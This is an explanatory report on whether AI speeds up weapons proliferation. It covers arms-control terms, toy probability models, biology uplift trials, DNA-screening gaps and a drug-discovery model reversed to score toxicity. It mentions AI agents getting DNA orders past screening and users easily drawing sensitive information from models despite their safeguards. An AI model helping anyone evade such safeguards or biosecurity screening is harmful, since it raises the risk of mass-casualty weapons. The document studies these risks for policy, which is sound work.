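# AI, converging technologies and the spread of weapons: is proliferation accelerating, and why do major powers resist early regulation?

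## Proliferation, convergence and what acceleration would mean

Weapons proliferation is the spread of weapons, or of the ability to make them, to more states and groups, as well as the growth and improvement of existing arsenals. Diplomats mostly use the term for nuclear weapons, though the Council on Foreign Relations, in *What is nuclear proliferation?*, extends it to other destructive military technologies. Artificial intelligence can combine with biology, chemistry, nuclear engineering or computing to help people make weapons. It can also make existing weapons, above all drones, more autonomous and more lethal. Many governments want binding limits on AI-enabled weapons before their use becomes common, but the United States, Russia, China and other military powers have given various reasons for holding back.

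The common claim that AI is speeding up the spread of weapons usually combines several claims. Separating them requires some vocabulary, mostly from arms control, and a little arithmetic.

### Two directions of spread

Horizontal proliferation is the spread of weapons, or the means of making them, to actors that lacked them. Vertical proliferation is the growth or improvement of an existing arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Nonproliferation* page makes the same distinction for nuclear weapons. It includes terrorist groups as a horizontal proliferation concern because they have no territory that others could threaten to strike in order to deter them.

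Horizontal and vertical proliferation can move quite differently. The nine states that have nuclear weapons are the same nine that Richard Haass listed in 2024 in Project Syndicate's *The Other Proliferation*, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), found that all nine continued modernising their arsenals in 2025. Haass thought vertical proliferation, led by China but also involving Russia and the United States, was perhaps the more dangerous of the two.

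AI could contribute to horizontal proliferation, for example if an armed group used it to make a pathogen, and to vertical proliferation, for example if a nuclear-armed state used it to guide missiles more accurately. People who say that AI "drives proliferation" often mean only one of these, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

### The treaties, and what makes a rule binding

Four treaties come up repeatedly. Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations reprinted in 2010 as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, bars the nuclear-weapon states that have joined from transferring such weapons to anyone. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production, transfer, stockpiling and use of biological and toxin weapons. It has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page of the UN Office for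 Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in much the same way and requires its members to destroy any they hold. It had 193 members at the last count by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular arms, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, through separate protocols, and its members can add new protocols, according to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*.

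The CCW is where states discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. It had 128 parties in March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. It decides by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

A treaty or protocol legally binds the states that consent to it, while a political declaration is a public promise without legal force, and a government that breaks one suffers at most damage to its reputation. Much of the diplomacy over military AI is about which of the two a text will be. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", a phrase that leaves its legal status open. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces the wording to Russia's refusal to accept the verb "negotiate",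 and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise reported that the meeting ended without a mandate for a treaty. Early regulation here means binding limits that states agree before a weapon is in wide use, and an "instrument" of unknown legal status does not yet meet that definition.

### Dual use and convergence

A technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military applications. *A Critical Juncture* (Vestergaard, 2025), a policy memo written for a G7-led programme against weapons of mass destruction, lists many civilian uses. AI tools monitor and adjust gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Car and aircraft makers use 3D printing widely, as do hobbyists with no formal training. A ban that kept these tools from weapon-makers would also keep them from these civilian users, none of whom is making a weapon.

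The overlap goes further with AI, because a developer can create a dangerous ability without intending to. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on what happens as weapons-capable AI gets cheaper, gives the example of a model that companies train to find cheap substitutes for expensive industrial chemicals. The same skill would help someone find a cheap substitute for a nerve agent.

Convergence is the combination of AI with another technology to do what neither can do alone. Vestergaard uses the word more loosely, for several technologies maturing at once and advancing one another: AI, 3D printing and quantum technology as "enabling" technologies, and synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms) as one that creates new things. The stricter definition has the advantage that one can test it, by removing either technology and checking whether the result is still possible. A protein designed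 by an AI system meets this definition, because the design is only a file until a machine makes the corresponding DNA, and without the design the machine can only copy sequences that people already know. A weapons chemist who uses a chatbot to tidy up his purchase orders does not meet it, because his chemistry doesn't depend on the chatbot.

### From idea to use

A weapon of mass destruction has to pass through several hands-on phases before it can hurt anyone. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation with US Defense Department funding, divide this development pathway into five stages:

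- **Research** and development: working out what to make and how, up to pilot scale.
- **Acquisition:** getting the source materials, equipment and facilities.
- **Production:** making the critical material or components in quantity.
- **Weaponisation:** turning the product into a usable weapon, which can mean stabilising an agent, purifying it, or designing, assembling and testing a device.
- **Delivery:** getting the weapon to its target by some reliable means.

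Their central point about the list is that proliferation "requires mastery of all stages, not just one". A group with a superb design still has no weapon if it cannot keep its bacteria alive. Existing controls exploit this by focusing on the stages where physical goods change hands. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare every transfer of the chemicals on its schedules, and may send those on the two strictest schedules only to other members, as the treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, sets out in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*.

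The scheme fits weapons built from scratch, but it fits drones less well because buyers of finished drones skip most of the pathway.

AI can matter along it in three ways, and they act on different stages.

**AI can supply knowledge.** A general-purpose language model can gather scattered literature, explain a protocol, and tell a beginner what equipment a process needs and who sells it. This helps most with research and acquisition, and less with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Bajema and Zarka's interviewees also pointed out that models sometimes produce plausible errors, and that spotting them takes much of the expertise the user came for. That objection dates from September 2025 and weakens as models get more reliable. The difficulty of conveying hands-on skill depends less on how good the model is.

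More specialised AI systems, trained on curated scientific data, can improve designs by proposing proteins, predicting a molecule's toxicity, or searching through thousands of variants of a component. They are limited mainly by the available data. Civilian industries produce some of it; drug companies, for example, have studied toxicity for decades. But hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to study how to weaponise a pathogen, so, as Bajema and Zarka note, little relevant data exists for that stage. States with secret archives and money for custom models stand to gain more than groups that rely on public tools.

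**AI can run machines that turn digital instructions into physical results, such as drones, gene synthesisers and 3D printers.** Bajema and Zarka regard these machines as the likely intermediaries between AI and weapons. Once someone has the knowledge and a design, the remaining barriers are mostly physical, and a machine that follows instructions precisely can replace some of the manual skill required. It still needs feedstock, such as enriched uranium, which a 3D printer cannot make.

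*AI and Cheap Weapons* instead divides the field by outcome: easier access to existing weapons, the design of new "superweapons", and attacks by superintelligent AI itself. Two of these three outcomes are still speculative. The division by mechanism is more useful for studying causes, because each mechanism points to a stage of the pathway where researchers can look for an effect.

### Spread, pace and cause

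"AI is accelerating proliferation" contains three claims: that weapons are spreading, that they are spreading faster than before, and that AI is the reason. Each needs its own evidence, because some may be true and others false.

To tell whether weapons are spreading, analysts have to count cases, which is hard when those involved hide their activities. A rise in known cases may mean that there are more cases or that more are being detected. Even a reliable count shows only the level at one point in time. Choi (2026), in *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*, reported SIPRI's estimate that China has 620 nuclear warheads. Analysts would need a second estimate from another year to tell whether the stockpile is growing, and at least a third to tell whether its growth is accelerating.

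Proliferation accelerates when its pace rises, not when it continues at a steady pace. The two common ways of measuring pace can lead to opposite conclusions about the same arsenal. The figures below are invented.

| Year | Weapons held | Added in the year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 120 | 20 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 142 | 22 | 18.3% |
| 3 | 166 | 24 | 16.9% |

The state adds more weapons every year, so its buildup is accelerating when measured by yearly additions. It is also correct to say that the buildup is slowing, because its percentage growth rate falls every year. The rate falls because the additions rise by about a tenth while the existing stockpile rises by nearly a fifth.

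The better measure depends on the concern. If the concern is that every extra weapon, or every extra group that has one, brings its own danger, yearly additions matter most. If it is that each new owner will teach or sell to the next, the growth rate is a better sign of whether that process is strengthening. The growth rate is also the stricter test, because in a growing arsenal a rising growth rate always means rising yearly additions, but yearly additions can rise without the growth rate rising, as the table shows. People who claim that proliferation is accelerating should say which measure they mean, but in public debate they seldom do.

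Totals can also mislead because a change in the total shows only the net effect of adding and removing weapons. The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, slightly fewer than a year earlier. The total has been falling since the Cold War because states dismantle old warheads faster than they deploy new ones, which can look like gradual disarmament if only the total is considered. SIPRI expects this to reverse as dismantlement slows and deployment speeds up, according to AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*. When the total rises, part of the increase will come from slower dismantlement rather than faster building.

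### What AI would have changed

The question of cause is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. AI's effect on the spread of weapons is the difference between the actual spread and the spread that would have occurred over the same years without it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the number of armed groups acquiring some weapon rises from 20 a year to 30. If falling prices and a nearby war would have raised it to 28 anyway, AI accounts for two of the ten extra groups. AI can also contribute to the spread when there is no acceleration. If the number stays at 20 a year, but tighter export controls would have cut it to 12 had AI not helped buyers get around them, AI is responsible for eight groups a year.

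Finding AI in a weapons programme, even at every stage, therefore does not show that AI helped it much. Bajema and Zarka point out that scientists solved many of the problems in weapons development decades ago by ordinary means, so AI may add only a marginal gain or a costly complication.

For some tasks, researchers can create the missing comparison. They give one group an AI model and another only the internet and other ordinary means, set both the same task, and measure the difference in results, which is called uplift. (Bajema and Zarka use the word mainly for help to novices, and speak of "raising the ceiling" when AI lets skilled actors do things they couldn't do before.) Doing better on a task is still short of producing a weapon, but the difference has at least been measured.

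No such experiment is possible with states, because there is no second China that has everything but AI. Analysts have to ask, as historians would, whether the trend began before AI could have contributed, whether AI helped at the stage that was holding the programme back, and what else was going on. In comments to AFP, SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, attributed the rising nuclear danger to the breakdown of arms control agreements and competition among the great powers, both of which would exist without AI. On biological weapons, Bajema and Zarka observe that the relevant information has become more accessible over three decades, most of which passed before the first public chatbot. AI may still contribute in both cases, but a rising trend isn't evidence that it does until someone has accounted for the other causes.

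### Five stages, multiplied

A toy calculation shows why it matters so much which stage AI helps with. All the numbers are invented and do not represent any real weapon or group.

Say that a group setting out to make a weapon has a 0.2 chance of getting through research, 0.3 for acquisition, 0.3 for production, 0.2 for weaponisation and 0.5 for delivery. It must get through all five, so the chances multiply:

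0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0018

That is about one chance in 556. If an AI model helped the group greatly with research but with nothing else, and raised its chance of success at the first stage from 0.2 to 0.8, the overall chance would also rise fourfold, to 0.0072, or about one in 139.

Now suppose the group instead has a less impressive model that raises its chance at every stage by half, to 0.3, 0.45, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.75. No single improvement looks alarming, but together they multiply the overall chance by about 7.6 (1.5 to the fifth power), to roughly 0.0137, or one in 73. That is nearly twice the overall chance produced by the large improvement at one stage. An improvement of only about 32 per cent at each stage would have matched that large improvement.

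Help at any one stage can also raise the overall chance of success only so far. Research starts at a 0.2 chance of success, so a model that made it certain to succeed would multiply the overall chance by at most five (1 / 0.2). Delivery starts at 0.5, so help there can at most double it. The largest possible gains are at the stages most likely to fail, and an impressive demonstration at a stage that was never the main obstacle changes little.

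This is a reason not to treat a striking result from the research stage, where AI is strongest and easiest to test, as a measure of how much AI increases the danger of an attack. It is also a reason not to dismiss AI because it helps only a little at various stages.

The model treats the stages as independent, which is a serious flaw because a team good enough to get through research is probably better than average at production too. If one group in ten is skilled, with a 0.8 chance at every stage, and the other nine are novices with a 0.1 chance, the average chance at each stage is 0.17. Multiplying that across five stages gives about 0.00014. But the true average chance of completing all five is about 0.033, some 230 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the skilled tenth. Estimates that multiply average odds for a typical group may badly understate the risk from an unusually skilled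 one. The example gives some support to the experts in Bajema and Zarka's survey who called AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser".

Dependence between stages can also help defenders. A suspicious order at the acquisition stage may alert the police, which would end the group's chances at all three remaining stages.

### Capability and intent

That calculation covers only capability, meaning what an actor could do if it tried, and leaves out how many actors try. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, defines threat as intent multiplied by capability, and risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. Because the terms are multiplied, an actor with no intent poses no threat in this formula, however capable it is.

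In the toy model, intent determines the number of attempts. Ten attempts at odds of 0.0018 give an expected 0.018 successes. If AI multiplies the odds by four, the expected number rises to 0.072, but if three quarters of the would-be attackers then lose interest, it falls back to 0.018. Even a careful study of what models can do therefore covers only the odds of success, not the number of attempts.

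Bajema and Zarka think that much of the writing on AI and biological weapons makes this omission, and so inflates alarm about biology and gives too little attention to chemical and nuclear weapons. Their interviewees mostly doubted that AI changes the decision to seek biological weapons, even where it lowers some barriers. Armed groups tend to stay with methods they know, and conventional weapons are easier to get, use and control.

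At least one group has had strong intent and ample money but lacked the necessary knowledge, the combination for which a well-informed AI would matter most. That group was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, it failed with botulinum toxin because its members could not tell one natural strain from another, and with anthrax because they were growing a vaccine strain. Its sarin was too impure to kill on the scale it wanted. The essay claims that technical help would have made these weapons "many orders of magnitude more lethal", which is a rather confident guess about something no one can observe. A knowledgeable adviser could have quickly corrected the choice of strain, but making pure sarin in quantity depends partly on equipment and practice, where advice helps less.

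Intent can also depend on capability. The Federation of American Scientists warns that its formula is a heuristic whose terms influence one another, and that threat actors adapt. If a weapon becomes much easier to make, people who never considered making it may start to. A low number of attempts in the past, when they were hard, may therefore be a poor guide to how many there would be if they became easy.

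## AI with biology: what the experiments show

Researchers have probably done more to measure uplift in biology than in any other weapons field. Two studies from February 2026 found different results on different kinds of task. In the first, people with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as people who had only the internet. The second tested laboratory work, and found that people with AI were no more likely to complete it than those with only the internet. Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old.

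### Chatbots and design models

This field involves two kinds of AI system. Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly give advice. This helps most with research and acquisition and least with weaponisation. LLMs can also advise on production, for example by suggesting from a photograph why an experiment failed, but a person still has to do the work.

Biological design models are trained on the sequences of proteins and genomes rather than on ordinary text, and they generate new sequences. They are used at the research stage, where they could extend what skilled scientists are able to do. They are of little use to a beginner, because their output is a string of letters that takes training to judge and a laboratory to test.

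The division is becoming less clear now that LLMs can operate other software. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave LLM agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) three jobs that mix biology with programming, such as writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, a robot running scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences. This suggests an LLM can do some production work, though the checks covered only one routine operation in a well-equipped laboratory.

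### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone got four hours of training in using LLMs. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, on devices that blocked AI tools. The AI group could use the best models of the day from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants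 worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who scored their samples did not know who had used AI.

The study had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), getting cells to produce a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core workflow and together model reverse genetics, in which scientists make a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included things they did not need.

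Hardly anyone completed the core workflow. Four people in the AI group did so, and five in the internet group.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core workflow, all participants | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability that the AI group would do at least this well by luck if AI made no difference. For the core workflow, it is about three in four. Only the bottom row has a P value below the conventional cut-off of 0.05. That result deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks, and participants who kept attending may differ from those who dropped out.

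There were more signs that AI helped participants make progress on the tasks. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability of a real benefit at 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task. They also pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

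### What nine completions can show

The trial's size was reasonable for the results its designers expected. They assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core workflow. Outside forecasters expected lower rates, but they were still too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results were known. The respondents' forecasts came to 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group.

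The internet group had only five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance on the test that Hong and colleagues used. That is 17 per cent of the AI group, more than two and a half times the rate with the internet alone. The study would have reported a smaller benefit, even a real one, as no significant difference. Hong and colleagues estimated about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

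So the trial is good evidence against the most alarming possibility, that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists within a summer. But it does little to rule out that they could double beginners' low success rate, which would matter a lot if many people were trying.

A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways, because participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to buy anything, set anything up or join the tasks into one continuous project. It would be easier in other ways, because a determined group could study at home, ask for help and work for longer than eight weeks, none of which participants could do.

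### Answering and doing

Results from tests taken at a computer are quite different. The best-known, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), has questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images, and requires the person or model to select every correct statement. Expert virologists average about 22 per cent. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of them on questions in their own specialties, according to a post by a senior author on the Active Site trial for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Participants in that trial had access to o3.

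In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how well beginners do computer-based biology work with LLMs. They gave 57 people hard problems from eight sets, including the VCT, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, the beginners with LLMs also beat the experts.

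*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, so the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. (Those rounded figures give a ratio nearer 3.4 than the 4.16 multiplier.) The comparison with experts is also a little unfair, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI, while the novices had ample time. Even so, an effect this large is hard to dismiss. Nearly nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

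Before the Active Site results came out, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a small pilot experiment. They asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, giving some an AI reasoning model and the others only the internet. The results favoured the AI group but were not statistically significant, and with only ten people they could hardly have been. They are consistent with either a modest benefit from AI or none.

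A model that outscores virologists on a test did little for beginners at the bench, partly because the experts who write test questions have already worked out which details matter and what to ask. A beginner with a dish of dying cells knows neither, and can't tell whether the model's reply is any good. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this even in work at the computer, where models working alone often beat novices who were using them. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single LLM, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to read about one. By the end, the AI group rated the models' help lower than it had in week two, while the internet group had become more confident that AI would have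 helped.

Small errors also matter more in long laboratory tasks than on tests. One wrong step in ten can ruin a month of work, while a person who gets one question in ten wrong still gets a high mark.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) cast doubt on the usual reading of the Active Site result, which is that the beginners lacked the tacit knowledge they needed and that better chatbots would not have changed much. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND, they re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. An early step in that task, working out which pieces of DNA to use, can be done entirely at a computer.

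The notebooks showed that 29 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials used the right pieces and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) made the right product. Of the others, 27 used the wrong pieces and four used the wrong method. The original coding gave a success rate of only 21 per cent because it counted all 56 people who had requested the right pieces, although many had requested wrong ones too. That lower rate had suggested that the other 44 failed at the hands-on work.

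Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41 per cent as an upper limit, since people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. They found that the models had often given wrong advice at this step. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If that is right, poor advice was part of the barrier in the 2025 trial, and repeating the trial with current models would probably show more uplift.

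Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also written for SecureBio. They argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it, but learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse require mainly the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience offers weak protection.

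The Active Site data partly support Jia and colleagues. In the internet group, which had no AI, 71 of 76 people failed to complete the core workflow. But more than half managed cell culture, which was expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Basic skills may be easy to learn one at a time but hard to combine, and how hard depends on how often things go wrong in ways that the manuals don't cover. Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is some evidence but not a measurement.

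### What testers report about newer models

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has reported stronger effects than Hong and colleagues did. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, and the institute checked feasibility in a laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. The first result concerns writing a plan, so it agrees quite well with Zhang and colleagues. The claim about hands-on success conflicts with the Active Site trial, but outsiders can't tell by how much without the underlying numbers.

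The AI company Reflection ran a small planning trial before it released its Beam model in late 2026. Novices had five hours to draw up a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. Because of the small sample and one extreme result, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes only that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial does not support even that conclusion, because it had no comparison group using the internet without AI, and its sample was too small and noisy to establish that there was no effect. The laboratory trials Reflection has begun for more capable models should be more informative.

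The largest American developers now act as if their models could help people make biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in that family "High" for biological and chemical risk, and Notebookcheck reported the same rating for the later GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model falls short of the higher threshold. It treats the model as past the lower one, though it admits that this is hard to say with full confidence.

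These ratings are decisions about precautions. A company that cannot rule out a danger has good reason to install safeguards anyway, so a "High" rating is weaker evidence of uplift than a trial would be. The ratings also describe what a model can do without its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

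Test scores are becoming less useful for tracking progress. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent on the VCT, far above the expert average but within a few points of other recent Claude models. Either progress on these questions has stalled or the test no longer separates strong models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) favours something like the second explanation for biology tests in general, arguing that many tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are mostly in the hard tasks that should matter most for real risk.

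### Novices or experts?

Both of the bench trials above used beginners, though several planning trials have tested people with training in biology. Beginners are worth studying because billions of people have no laboratory training, while there are few virologists. If AI removed the need for training, far more people could attempt an attack.

Critics reply that trials with novices measure the wrong people. An expert can already do the bench work, asks better questions and notices when the model is wrong, so any dangerous level of help should reach experts first. By the time a novice trial shows a large effect, more skilled people may have had the ability for a year or more. The stage-odds example in the previous section is consistent with this, since nearly all of its successes came from the skilled tenth.

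There are few experts, and even fewer who want to kill people. Experts also need less help with known weapons than non-experts do, but AI could speed up their difficult work or cover the parts of a project outside their specialty.

In testing, Anthropic's biology experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights on a par with a world-leading expert). The median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Reviewers also found that it got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as figures. People who knew how to challenge the model usually caught such errors, while others carried them into their plans. This is a fairly direct reason to expect experts to gain more from the model than novices.

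In an earlier trial, PhD-level biologists planned a virology project using various models. *Section 2*, an online copy of the results, reports that those using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, while those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. This is a clear improvement from one model generation to the next, but none of the plans was fully workable.

A defensive exercise offers some evidence about trained biologists who are not specialists in the relevant field. Two plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, all with PhDs, were each paired with someone skilled in using LLMs and had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every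 measure. No team worked without AI, so the exercise cannot show how much the model contributed, although seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without AI.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices. This group probably deserves more attention than complete novices or virologists, because it is far larger than the number of virologists and its members know enough to catch some of a model's mistakes.

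How close the models are to replacing rare specialists is disputed. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 stayed below the higher threshold, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the later decision on Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for that threshold since May, and urged it to commission independent risk assessments. The complaint seems fair, because Anthropic sets the threshold, designs many of the tests and sells the product.

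Anthropic provided a little evidence about real users in September 2026, when it disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that state-backed research groups were among the users. That title goes too far, because research that could support a weapon may have another purpose. The cases fit the view that trained users are the ones to worry about, but there are only five, and a search for dangerous biology tends to find people with training in biology.

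### Designed genomes and DNA orders

In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research non-profit, reported the most striking result with biological design models. They had used AI models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They started from a small, well-studied phage, had roughly 300 candidates made, and found 16 that worked. Earlier systems had designed single proteins. A genome is harder to design because all its genes have to function together.

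This is convergence in the strict sense, but only a limited step towards weapons. The phage has one of the smallest known genomes, has been studied for decades, and is safe and quick to test, which matters when about 95 per cent of the designs fail. The models' developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. The work required a team of specialists, so it extended what experts could do without helping novices.

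Most laboratories order the DNA for their designed sequences from specialist companies. Many of these companies screen orders by using software to compare each sequence with known dangerous ones, and staff review any match and the customer. Screening is therefore a control on acquisition, and one of the few that apply to both experts and novices.

In October 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft reported a gap in the software used to screen DNA orders. They used AI protein-design tools to produce altered versions of proteins of concern, and the software missed many of them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's developers to fix it. The updated software caught about 97 per cent of the versions that the team thought most likely to still work.

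About 3 per cent of those versions still got through. The team never made any of the proteins, so it does not know how many would have worked, and the gap may have been more or less serious than it looked. The update also covers only orders placed with companies that use it. Gounder, writing about the September 2026 cases, described gaps in the rules on DNA screening and stressed that Anthropic had acted without any law requiring it to.

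Language models have also started to do some of this design work. Liu and colleagues found that agents beat the median expert on three tasks, one of which was getting orders past screening. Anthropic's results on a related test are less alarming. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, and the company plans to drop the test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a living cell.

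### Spread, pace and cause in biology

None of these experiments counts biological weapons or the groups that have them, so they cannot show that the weapons themselves are spreading. The five cases from September come closest to field evidence, but there is no earlier count to compare them with.

However, part of the ability to make such weapons is spreading. Zhang and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute both found that beginners can now get answers and plans that used to require a specialist. By the summer of 2025, the ability to carry out those plans had spread much less.

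The evidence on pace is more limited. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models gave better advice in 2026 than in 2025, but two points in time cannot show acceleration. Scores on the VCT have flattened, possibly because of the test itself. It is reasonable to expect acceleration in biology in the coming years, but no one has measured it yet.

Biology has better evidence than the other fields about what AI causes, because its experiments include comparison groups. When people with AI clearly outperform people with only the internet on the same tasks, AI is very likely the reason. For laboratory work, the best comparison suggests that the models of 2025 could have done anything from slightly reducing people's performance to more than doubling it. A similar trial with current models would do more than anything else to narrow that range.

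## AI with chemistry and nuclear engineering: better designs, physical obstacles

Researchers have published far less experimental work on AI and chemical or nuclear weapons than on AI and biology. The best-known experiment in chemistry took place entirely on a computer. For nuclear weapons, the main evidence is expert opinion and a mathematical model.

### A drug-discovery model in reverse

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described an experiment in which they made a commercial drug-discovery model search for toxic molecules. Such a model proposes molecules, predicts their properties, and scores each one to steer the next round of proposals. Normally a molecule gains points if it looks useful as a medicine and loses points if it looks toxic. The team changed the scoring so that toxicity earned points. In under six hours the model listed about 40,000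 candidates, by the team's count. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer drug design, the candidates included known chemical warfare agents and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity.

The change was small, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose two molecules both score 6 for usefulness, but one scores 1 for toxicity and the other 9. If the model subtracts toxicity from usefulness, the totals are 5 and −3, so it favours the safer molecule. If it adds toxicity instead, the totals are 7 and 15, so it favours the more toxic one. This requires no new chemical knowledge, because a model must already be able to predict toxicity to avoid it.

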